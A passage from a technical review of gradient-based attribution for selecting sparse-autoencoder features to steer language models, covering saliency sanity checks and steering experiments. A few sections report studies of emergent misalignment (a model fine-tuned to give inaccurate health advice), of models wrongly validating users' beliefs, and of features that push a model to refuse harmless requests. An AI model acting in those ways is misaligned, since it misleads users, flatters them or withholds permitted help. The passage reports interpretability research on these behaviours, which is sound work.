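| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 |

EAP-IG beat the plain gradient in all six cases. The benchmark's other measure ignores signs and checks how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. On that measure, EAP-IG did better for GPT-2 and Qwen but worse in all three tests on Gemma-2-2B, the larger of the two models Mueller and colleagues used.

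### Integrating along the steering path

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies the same idea to steering itself. The experiments add a concept vector, such as one for "bread", to layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. To find the later features that carry the effect, the paper multiplies two derivatives and integrates over the steering strength:

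$$\mathrm{NI}_f = \frac{1}{\Delta L}\int_0^{s} \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_f}\,\frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s'}\,ds'$$

*A_f* is the activation of feature *f*, *L* is the target quantity, and Δ*L* is the total change in *L* when the steering strength goes from zero to *s*. The derivative of *L* with respect to *A_f* measures how strongly the target responds to the feature, and the derivative of *A_f* with respect to the steering strength measures how strongly the feature responds to steering. A feature scores highly only if both responses are strong. The paper integrates over the steering strength because the SAE's ReLUs and the softmax in attention make both derivatives change with it.

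Each point on the path takes about as much compute as four forward passes, regardless of the number of features. For the concept "bread", the method gave a high score to a layer-45 feature that normally promotes the answer "No". This feature had also come first in a simpler ranking of active features by how strongly their decoder directions favor "No" over "Yes". Undoing steering's effect on the top 200 features in that ranking lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%, so these features affect the answer.

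The method is used to explain how a chosen steering vector works, not to choose which feature to steer. Using it to choose would require a separate path for each candidate feature, because moving all the candidates along one path would amplify thousands of features at once and produce activations unlike anything the model normally processes.

With a JumpReLU encoder, if a feature crosses its threshold partway along the path, only the effect of its growth after that point is attributed to the feature, and the rest is attributed to the SAE's reconstruction error.

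### Measuring a short list

The practical alternative is to follow Nanda's advice and check only the best candidates with a real intervention, here by steering with each one. Measuring the probe's logit for 50 candidates on 100 sentences takes 5,000 forward passes.

Exact measurements of some components can also correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors within one prompt have the same sign. They measured 256 components per layer. Some were a small representative sample, whose median error they used to shift all the unmeasured estimates, and the others were the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

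This correction wouldn't help much in choosing a feature, because adding the same amount to every unmeasured estimate leaves their order unchanged, and both approaches already found the ten largest effects almost perfectly. For ablation, the correction would probably be zero, because most SAE features are inactive and their estimates are already exact.

A second version is closer to the averaged feature score. It measures each component's typical error on some prompts and uses it to correct the component's estimated average effect on others. Zhang and colleagues found that this correction reduced the error in attention heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% on name prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. They have not yet tested either version on SAE features.

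A short list makes it easy to discard features whose scores were too high, but it omits features whose scores were too low, such as the saturated past-tense feature. Kramár and colleagues propose a statistical check for such omissions. They change random subsets of the remaining components together, compare the effects of subsets that contain a given component with those of subsets that don't, and calculate an upper bound on the largest effect the list could have missed. The check assumes that the effects of separate changes roughly add up, which is less likely to hold when each change is as large as a steering step.

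## Do saliency scores reflect what a network has learned?

A saliency map can look convincing without depending much on the network. An edge detector, for example, can outline a bird without using a network. Since 2017, researchers have tested saliency methods by altering the weights, inputs or gradients and checking how the maps change. Most of these tests use images, so their results apply only partly to SAE features.

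### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the parameter randomization test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the map for the same image at each stage. In the label randomization test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a method's maps barely change in these tests, they can't show what the network learned.

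They ran the parameter test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and both tests on small networks that classify images of digits and clothes. They tested gradient-based scores described in earlier sections, as well as GradCAM and guided backpropagation. GradCAM sums the outputs of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU if the ReLU's input or the returning signal is negative, so it applies both the gradient's rule and the DeconvNet's.

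| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still looks plausible |

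The plain gradient, which the 2013 saliency map uses, passed both tests. Gradient times input had mixed results. In Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, and the maps were also similar by a rank correlation that ignored signs. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 0.9 and 1. If their gradients are 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.2, the products are 0, 0, 0.36 and −0.2. If the gradients are instead −0.6, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.5, the products are 0, 0, −0.27 and 0.5. The two sets of gradients have little in common, but a map that ignores signs highlights the last two pixels both times because the first two have a value of zero. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this on ImageNet by multiplying each image by pairs of random vectors and finding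 that the products stayed similar even when the vectors differed greatly. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) gives the same explanation for integrated gradients, which also multiply by a factor that doesn't depend on the network's weights.

### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can determine the outcome of a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so an accurate map of a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network that preserves the shapes in its input may produce a similar map, and the similarity then can't be used to judge the saliency method.

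They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, each image combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the espresso image it highlighted the espresso. The evidence is limited to example images and two methods, but it shows that guided backpropagation's maps sometimes depend on the weights.

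Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the tests can rank methods in the wrong order. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies. If a map is accurate, this should sharply lower the class score. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does badly in the parameter test.

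One of several reasons they give for the conflict is that the parameter test gives noisy maps good scores. Two maps of unrelated random numbers look very different, so a method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which raises their scores for the same reason.

Another reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do, and an accurate map should show this both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single neuron with random weights and two equally large groups of inputs. If every input in one group is at least ten times as large as every input in the other, and the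 strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group contributes more at most about 3% of the time.

Skip connections have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals because the skip connection carried most of the signal past that layer. The maps hardly changed, as they should, given that the scores were largely preserved. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization affects a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

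Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients pass the parameter test if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. This gives some reason to trust Mueller and colleagues' procedure, which also keeps the signs.

Others have tried to fix the methods or the test. Gupta and Arora (2019) computed a map for every possible label and removed pixels from a label's map when they scored higher for other labels, which helped existing methods pass the test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the parameter test. One averages over noisy samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes when all the weights are random, instead of comparing maps directly.

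Researchers still use the original test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to the last three layers of an image classifier as a complementary check and cites Binder and colleagues' objections. *Position* (2026), an argument about the stability of explanations, warns that one method passing the test doesn't validate another. The plain gradient's good results therefore don't show that gradient times activation is valid.

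### A randomization test for feature rankings

The same tests could apply to Mueller and colleagues' ranking. Randomizing only the layers above the SAE would change the gradients but not the feature activations. Most features are inactive at any given token, so they would score zero before and after randomization.

These zeros would make the two rankings look similar even if the gradients had nothing in common. Suppose *u* and *v* are a feature's gradients before and after randomization, both drawn independently from a normal distribution centered on zero. When very few features are active, the correlation between the absolute scores across all features is

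$$\mathrm{corr}(|f u|,\,|f v|) \approx \frac{(E|u|)^2}{E[u^2]} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

With signs included, the correlation is zero. A fair test would therefore compare signed scores, or only the scores of active features.

Strong activations can still dominate the ranking. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 and 99 others have an activation of 1. With random gradients, the strong feature ranks first about 40% of the time. If real gradients were no more informative than random ones, gradient times activation would mostly pick strongly active features, which a researcher could find without computing gradients. Shu and colleagues' ablations suggest that real gradients are more informative than that.

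Skip connections make the result harder to interpret. They carry the vector at the SAE's layer through to the final layer, so if the probe reads the final vector directly, the gradient for feature *i* at the probe's token always includes *w* · *d_i*, as it would for a probe on the SAE's layer. Randomizing the later layers' weights doesn't change this term. If the ranking doesn't change either, the scores probably depend mainly on which features line up with the probe, and very little on how the later layers use them.

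The label test is simpler to adapt. A researcher can shuffle the concept labels, train a new probe and rank the features again. Features that rank at the top with both real and shuffled labels probably have large activations or effects in general, and no special connection to the concept.

### Moving the zero point

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the inputs instead of the weights. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's constant terms to compensate. In general, if *m* is the shift, the new constant is

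$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

Every neuron then receives the same total as before, so the two networks make identical predictions and have identical gradients, but gradient times input changes. Suppose a black background pixel has a value of 0, a white digit pixel has a value of 1, and both have a gradient of 0.3. Their original scores are 0 and 0.3. After the shift, the pixel values are −1 and 0, so the scores are −0.3 and 0, and the background seems to matter instead of the digit.

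The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel. To give pixel *i* any desired score *ŝ_i*, one can set

$$m_i = \frac{\hat{s}_i}{g_i} - x_i$$

as long as its gradient *g_i* isn't zero. Kindermans and colleagues designed such a shift to make a digit's map show a hand-drawn cat. For integrated gradients, the result depends on the baseline. A black image works as a baseline when every pixel shifts equally, because the baseline shifts too, but it fails when the shift is a checkered pattern.

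In principle, one could make the same change to SAE features. Adding *m* to a feature's activation and subtracting *m d_i* from the decoder's fixed offset leaves the reconstruction unchanged but adds *m* times the feature's gradient to its score. However, the feature would then be active on nearly every token, which SAE training discourages. An activation of zero is therefore usually meaningful, unlike a pixel value of zero, which is often just a convention of the image format.

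This protection is weaker for features that are active almost everywhere, because moving their zero point reduces sparsity only slightly. It also disappears if the researcher replaces the encoder with a projection of the activation vector onto the decoder direction, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do. Adding a constant to the vector then changes the projection, although subtracting the feature's average cancels the change. Finally, the zero point is specific to one SAE. Another SAE trained on the same layer may divide the same vector among different features with their own zero points.

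### Fragile maps

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou kept the network fixed and looked for tiny changes to an image that would leave the predicted class the same but move the most salient pixels elsewhere. They succeeded with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The explanation lies in the curvature of the class score. If *H* is the matrix of the score's second derivatives, a small change *δ* in the image changes the gradient by about

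$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

In a direction of high curvature, this change can be large even if the score itself hardly moves.

People rarely choose example sentences to mislead a feature ranking, so deliberate attacks are a minor concern for steering. But the same curvature can give a feature different scores on two nearly identical sentences, so one example is weak evidence about a feature.

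### Gradients that ordinary data does not determine

A network's gradients can also be misleading without any change to its inputs. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) that someone can alter a classifier to produce almost any explanation they choose while it behaves the same on realistic data. This is possible because realistic data occupies only a small part of the input space. The classifier's outputs on that data determine how it changes between realistic inputs, but not how it changes in other directions.

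Suppose two features always have equal activations in real text, and compare

$$z_A = f_1, \qquad z_B = f_1 - 3(f_1 - f_2)$$

The two functions, *f₁* and *f₂*, have the same output on all real text, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 3). When both features have an activation of 1, gradient times activation ranks feature 1 first for *f₁* and feature 2 first for *f₂*.

Anders and colleagues suggest keeping only the part of the gradient that points in directions in which real data varies. Here that direction is (1, 1), and both gradients become (0.5, 0.5). This makes sense for explaining the output on normal text, but it would be a mistake when steering with one feature, because steering changes *f₁* without changing *f₂*. Raising *f₁* by 1 raises the first function by 1 and lowers the second by 2, as the original gradients predict.

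The greater risk comes from the probe. It is trained only on natural activation vectors, so its weights may be nearly arbitrary in directions that those vectors rarely take. Steering with a feature could push the model's activations in such a direction and greatly raise the probe's logit, even if the text doesn't change.

### Adding the same function to every class score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found another problem for classifiers with several class scores. If *h(x)* is any function of the input, adding it to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged:

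$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+h(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

But the gradient of *S_c* changes by the gradient of *h*, which can be anything. Two classifiers can therefore assign the same probabilities to every input and still have completely different saliency maps. The 2013 map has this weakness because Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the score before softmax.

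A binary probe with one logit doesn't have it. Its probability determines its logit:

$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \nabla z = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

Adding *h* to the logit would change the probability wherever *h* isn't zero, so two probes that give the same probabilities throughout some region around an example also have the same logits and gradients there. A classifier with two class scores has the same property if the target quantity is *S₁* − *S₂*, because *h* cancels. Similarly, *h* cancels in the difference between two answer logits in Nanda's attribution patching.

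This guarantee holds only if the two probes agree on all nearby vectors. If they agree only on real text, their gradients can still differ, as in the example with two equal features.

### Removing the highest-scoring pixels

Many researchers test a saliency map by removing or adding pixels in order of their scores, highest first. In a deletion test, the class probability should fall quickly as the pixels are removed. In an insertion test, which starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels back, the probability should rise quickly.

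The results depend on details that have little to do with the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) scored maps for a small network that classifies 32-by-32-pixel images. The methods compared included plain gradients, gradient times input and an edge detector. The tests replaced pixels with either the average color or random colors, and choices such as the replacement color could significantly change a map's measured quality. The tests also ranked methods inconsistently from image to image, and different tests didn't seem to measure the same property.

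In the example from *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), the last row is a mask that the paper's own method learned without a smoothness penalty. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Map | Deletion | Insertion into a blurred image | Insertion into a gray image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
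| Learned mask | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The learned mask is by far the best at insertion but worse than the random mask at deletion. Gradient times input beats the random mask on all three metrics, though only narrowly at deletion.

An image with gray holes is also unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network's probability may fall because the holes are unfamiliar and not because they removed useful information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to avoid this problem. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image and trains a new network on the altered images. A large drop in accuracy indicates that the pixels carried information the new network couldn't get from the rest of the image. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation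 did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only some methods that combine many noisy maps, such as averaging the squared gradients, beat random selection.

ROAR also has limitations. Images contain so much repetition that a new network still reached about 63.5% accuracy on ImageNet after Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels. If two pixels carry the same information, removing one may not lower a new network's accuracy, even if the original network relied on it completely. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. For example, a bird-shaped hole still helps a new network recognize birds. Tomsett and colleagues add that ROAR requires a lot of computation and can't evaluate an individual map.

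These problems are smaller for SAE features. Zero is a normal value for most features, so ablating one doesn't make the activation vector obviously unusual, although ablating many at once still can. Retraining would test whether a new model could perform well without the feature, which is irrelevant to steering the existing model.

Work on image maps is moving towards direct measurement. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites Adebayo and colleagues' results as a reason to test maps by changing the image. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), Møller, Ibragimov and Igel train a second network to produce rankings that do well at insertion. This network beat existing methods on average at insertion and deletion. That is partly to be expected, since it was trained on the test itself, but it also passed the parameter test and did well on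 other measures. They write that fast gradient methods usually have low faithfulness, especially in convolutional networks.

A more direct approach is to build a task in which the right answer is known. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) does this with SMERF, a set of artificial images and classifiers. The researchers knew which parts of each image the classifier used, and could vary how complex its rule was. They found that existing saliency methods had serious limitations, particularly with complex rules. Yona and Greenfeld's espresso images follow the same idea, and a method can do well on them because the rule is simple.

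### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that some attribution methods can do no better than guessing at questions about a model's behavior, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. The theorems cover methods that are both complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method from game theory, have both properties. The theorems also assume that the model could be any member of a fairly flexible family, such as neural networks.

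Suppose two models, A and B, each have a single feature with a baseline of 0 and a current activation of 2. In both, the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current activation. In model A, the output rises in a straight line. In model B, it rises to 1.5 at an activation of 1.5 and then falls to 1. Any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models, but raising the feature slightly from 2 raises the output in model A and lowers it in model B.

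Gradient times activation gives 1 for model A and −2 for model B, so it distinguishes them. The three-feature example showed that it isn't complete in general, so the theorems don't apply to it. For a small enough change, the sign of the gradient correctly predicts whether the output will rise.

This doesn't help much with a large steering step. Imagine a model C that matches model A up to an activation of 3 and then falls steeply. Both models have the same gradient at 2, but setting the feature to 10 raises A's output and lowers C's. No score that uses only the gradient at the current activation can distinguish them. The ranking is useful for large steps only if the model's response is reasonably regular, which researchers can check by steering. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly.

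In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these problems and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different methods estimate the effects of different changes. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report choices such as the baseline along with the scores.

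### Has the SAE learned anything?

Feature rankings have a further problem that pixel maps don't, because an SAE's features are also learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of the parameter test to these features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, a feature's description predicted where it was active about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

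The features of the trained models and the random copies still differed. In the trained models, features in later layers became less tied to single tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while most features in the random copies remained specific to one or a few tokens. A feature can therefore have a clear description just because it detects a particular word.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they trained the directions too but kept them close to their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights. Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, next to the layer that Mueller and colleagues used.

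These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, versus 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few features, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on making targeted changes to the model's factual answers. The last result matters most for steering because it suggests that a direction can be useful for changing a model even if SAE training has barely changed that direction.

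Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial vectors made from 3,200 known features. When the features' frequencies varied realistically, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. A rare concept may therefore have no feature of its own in the dictionary, in which case ranking can only identify the best of the available features.

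The gradient still correctly gives the effect of a small push along a decoder direction, even a random one. A direction that reliably produces the past tense is useful wherever it came from. But a high score isn't evidence that the language model uses the feature as a unit, and a clear description of the feature adds less support for that than it seems to.

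## Do features chosen by attribution steer better?

So far, features chosen by attribution have usually changed a model's behavior more than features chosen by how active they are. It is less clear whether they change only the intended behavior. Some experiments also measured success in nearly the same way they chose the features.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues generated their sentences from grammar rules, so they knew the voice, tense, sentiment and domain of each one. Voice and tense have two values each, sentiment has three and domain has four, for 11 values in all. They trained their own SAEs on 382,459 of these sentences. In some versions of the training data, they made positive sentiment and the science domain occur together more often, to see whether the SAEs would confuse the two.

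By default, they chose the feature whose activation correlated best with each value of a concept, such as positive, neutral or negative sentiment. They set that feature to five times its maximum and recorded how the logits of all the values changed. These logits come from probes that read the final layer and have a separate logit for each value.

Let *S_ij* be the change in the logit of value *j* after steering with the feature chosen for value *i*. The two scores are

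$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|}$$

where the sums cover only the values of the other three concepts. Selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with its side effects. Independence compares the effect of a concept's own feature with the effects that other concepts' features have on it.

If a past-tense feature raises the past-tense logit by 4 and changes the nine logits for voice, sentiment and domain by a total of 10, its selectivity is 4/10 = 0.4. A score above 1 means the intended effect is larger than all the side effects combined. A feature that changed every logit equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the concept.

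The table gives average scores for features chosen by correlation, with the best score in parentheses. The second column gives the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the SAE's training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia-70M, independence | Pythia-70M, selectivity | Gemma-2-2B, independence | Gemma-2-2B, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
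| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering with these features tends to affect their own concepts most, but the side effects are large. For the ReLU SAE in Gemma-2-2B, trained on concepts with a correlation of 0.1, the side effects add up to about four times the intended effect. Training on more strongly correlated concepts didn't consistently make this worse.

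In tests without steering, most features predicted only one concept. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering with one of these features to affect only its concept, but the table shows that often isn't the case.

### Larger effects, slightly lower selectivity

Mueller and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the features that had the highest average gradient times activation. The logits generally changed much more in both models, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. They show these results as heatmaps, without a table of scores. Their explanation is that the method selects features with large effects on the probe's logit and does not penalize features that also affect other concepts.

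Selectivity is the ratio of the intended effect to the side effects, so it stays the same if both grow by the same factor. If it falls slightly while the intended effect grows a lot, the side effects have grown by a slightly larger factor. For example, if the intended effect rises from 4 to 12 and selectivity falls from 0.40 to 0.36, the side effects rise from 10 to about 33.

Some of the increase may come from stronger steering. Gradient times activation favors features with large activations, and steering to five times the maximum pushes those features further. Correlation doesn't favor them, because doubling all of a feature's activations doesn't change how well they correlate with a label.

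Mueller and colleagues used similar multipliers for both selection methods, but similar multipliers can still produce pushes of different sizes. If the sizes differed, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better directions and how much from larger pushes. A researcher could get a larger push from a correlation-chosen feature just by raising its multiplier.

They also steered with two features at once, one for the target concept and one for an unrelated concept, using multipliers from 0.1 to 5. If the features don't interact, the effect of the pair should equal the sum of their separate effects. For correlation-chosen features, this sum predicted the real change with an *R²* between 0.98 and 1.00. The results for attribution-chosen features were largely the same.

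This result is guaranteed for the SSAEs. They act on the final layer, which the probe also reads, and the effect of two combined changes to a linear probe's input is always the sum of their separate effects. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, because half of the model lies between them and the probe.

The side effects therefore seem to come from single features that each affect several concepts, rather than from interactions between features. If so, a researcher might be able to cancel a side effect by adding a second feature. For example, if a past-tense feature also raises the science logit by 3, the second feature could lower it by 3. Mueller and colleagues didn't test this.

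### Selecting and measuring with similar probes

The larger effects come partly from the experiment's design. Mueller and colleagues chose the feature with the greatest estimated effect on a final-layer probe, then measured its effect with another final-layer probe for the same concept. This favors features chosen by attribution over those chosen by correlation, which are selected without the probe.

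The selection probe is binary and was trained on balanced data, while the measurement probe has a logit for each value. But both are linear and were trained to recognize the same concepts from similar sentences at the same layer, so their weights probably point in similar directions.

Strong steering can produce unusual activation vectors that raise a probe's logit without changing the text. Choosing the highest-scoring of thousands of features also favors features that score high because of errors in the probe's weights. Mueller and colleagues checked that the measuring probes were accurate, but only on sentences without steering.

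The problem is worst for the SSAEs, because there are no model layers between their features and the probe. Adding more of a direction that aligns with one probe will almost certainly raise the logit of a similar probe, whether or not the model's writing changes.

This objection applies less to the side effects. The probes for the other concepts weren't used to choose the feature, so the design doesn't guarantee that their logits will change. Unusual activation vectors could still exaggerate those changes.

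The paper includes a few generated texts as a check. Without steering, Gemma-2-2B continued "Once upon a time," with a story about a box of pencils. When steered with a science feature, it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When the feature came from an SAE trained only on data that paired science with positive sentiment, it also described the girl as "brave". Pythia-70M's text was repetitive with or without steering, so the effect of steering is harder to judge.

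These examples can't show which selection method is better, because the paper doesn't present texts from the two methods side by side. The appendix also says the features were chosen by the correlation method, while the figure's caption calls them "top-attribution" features.

### Grading the text itself

Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoided this circularity by steering a model, sampling new text and having GPT-5 grade it. Their first case study is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it misbehave more broadly. They fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate health information, then collected 35 pairs of answers from it, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt.

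For each feature, they computed an attribution score for both answers and subtracted one from the other. The target quantity is the log-loss of the answer, which is lower when the model finds the answer more likely. For a misaligned answer *C* and an aligned answer *C′*, the difference at one token of the prompt is

$$\delta_i(C) - \delta_i(C') = -\big((g_C - g_{C'})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((h - \bar{h})\cdot d_i\big)$$

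Here *g* is the gradient of the log-loss, *h* is the activation vector at that token, and *h̄* is the average vector over many prompts. The second factor is the same for both answers because the prompt comes before both, so only the gradient can differ between the misaligned answer and the aligned one.

They steered with each of the 100 highest-scoring features, suppressing it in the misaligned model to see whether misalignment fell and amplifying it in a separate aligned model to see whether misalignment rose. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. They also marked the range of effects that random features usually have.

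More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the models in the intended direction, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case study, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

This is stronger evidence than a probe's logit, because the grader judges new text and isn't used to choose the features. In this experiment, attribution worked better than looking for features that differ between the two models. But the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of multiplying an activation by a gradient, because attribution also used different information, comparing two answers from the same model rather than two models.

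The same feature came first in both case studies. It was also the strongest for steering the aligned models toward bad behavior, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. GPT-5 described the steered text as aggressive and incendiary, often with violent or extreme rhetoric.

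A feature that has such a strong effect on two different behaviors is probably not specific to either. Suppressing it to make a model more willing to criticize its users might also make the model's writing less forceful. Each case study measured only the behavior it was trying to change, so neither can rule this out.

### Features that make a model refuse

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a smaller experiment with the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. Earlier research had found that one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. The experiment measured how far the activation vector at layer 15 points in this direction, then took the gradient of that quantity with respect to the activations at layer 5. Each feature's score is the dot product of this gradient with the feature's decoder direction, summed over the tokens of the prompt. Unlike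 the other methods, this one doesn't multiply by the feature's activation.

The test used three handwritten requests, about hugging a person, running a lab experiment with a new bacterium and getting a client to transfer a payment. The model normally answers all three. Amplifying some of the top features made it refuse, usually for a reason related to the feature. Amplifying a feature for sexual content made it treat the question about hugging as a request for sexually explicit material, and amplifying one for infectious disease made it warn about a dangerous pathogen.

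Gradient times activation could easily have missed these features, because a feature for sexual content is probably inactive on an innocent question about hugging.

Random features had a smaller effect than the top ones, but only on the distance along the refusal direction. The experiment chose the top features using the gradient of that same distance, so this comparison is circular in the same way as Mueller and colleagues' probes. The refusals themselves are better evidence, but there are only a few, and the experiment does not compare these features with ones chosen by activation.

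### Making a model answer a different question

Shu and colleagues, whose ablation results appear in an earlier section, also tested steering. They used passages that each come with several questions, and tried to make Gemma-2-9B-Instruct answer a different question from the one in the prompt:

1. Find the top features for the question in the prompt and set them to zero at every token.
2. Find the top features for another question about the same passage.
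3. Insert those features, with the values they had for the other question.
4. Count how often the model gives the exact answer to the other question.

They compared the same two rankings as in their ablation test. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Features swapped | Chosen by activation | Chosen by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.18 | 4.58 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 7.99 |
| 20 | 2.19 | 4.78 |
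| 30 | 1.00 | 3.59 |
| About 51 | 0.20 | 3.39 |

Features chosen by attribution steered better in every row, but steering succeeded less than 8% of the time even in the best case. The difference was very small for a single feature, which is what Mueller and colleagues' procedure selects. In the ablation test, by contrast, removing one feature chosen by attribution had spoiled nearly four times as many answers as removing one chosen by activation.

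The experiment also puts the activation-based method at a disadvantage. For two questions about the same passage, the top 51 or so features by activation were about 90% the same, because most of the text was the same, so swapping them mostly put the same features back. The overlap was only about 50% for attribution, so those swaps changed more. The gradient has an advantage here because it depends on the question and not just the passage, but the test doesn't show how well features chosen by activation can steer in other settings.

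The two rankings had little overlap at the top. Only 18% of the top 51 or so features by activation were also among the top features by attribution. As a control, Shu and colleagues swapped the lowest-scoring features instead, and the success rate was zero. They didn't test random features.

### Removing gender from a classifier

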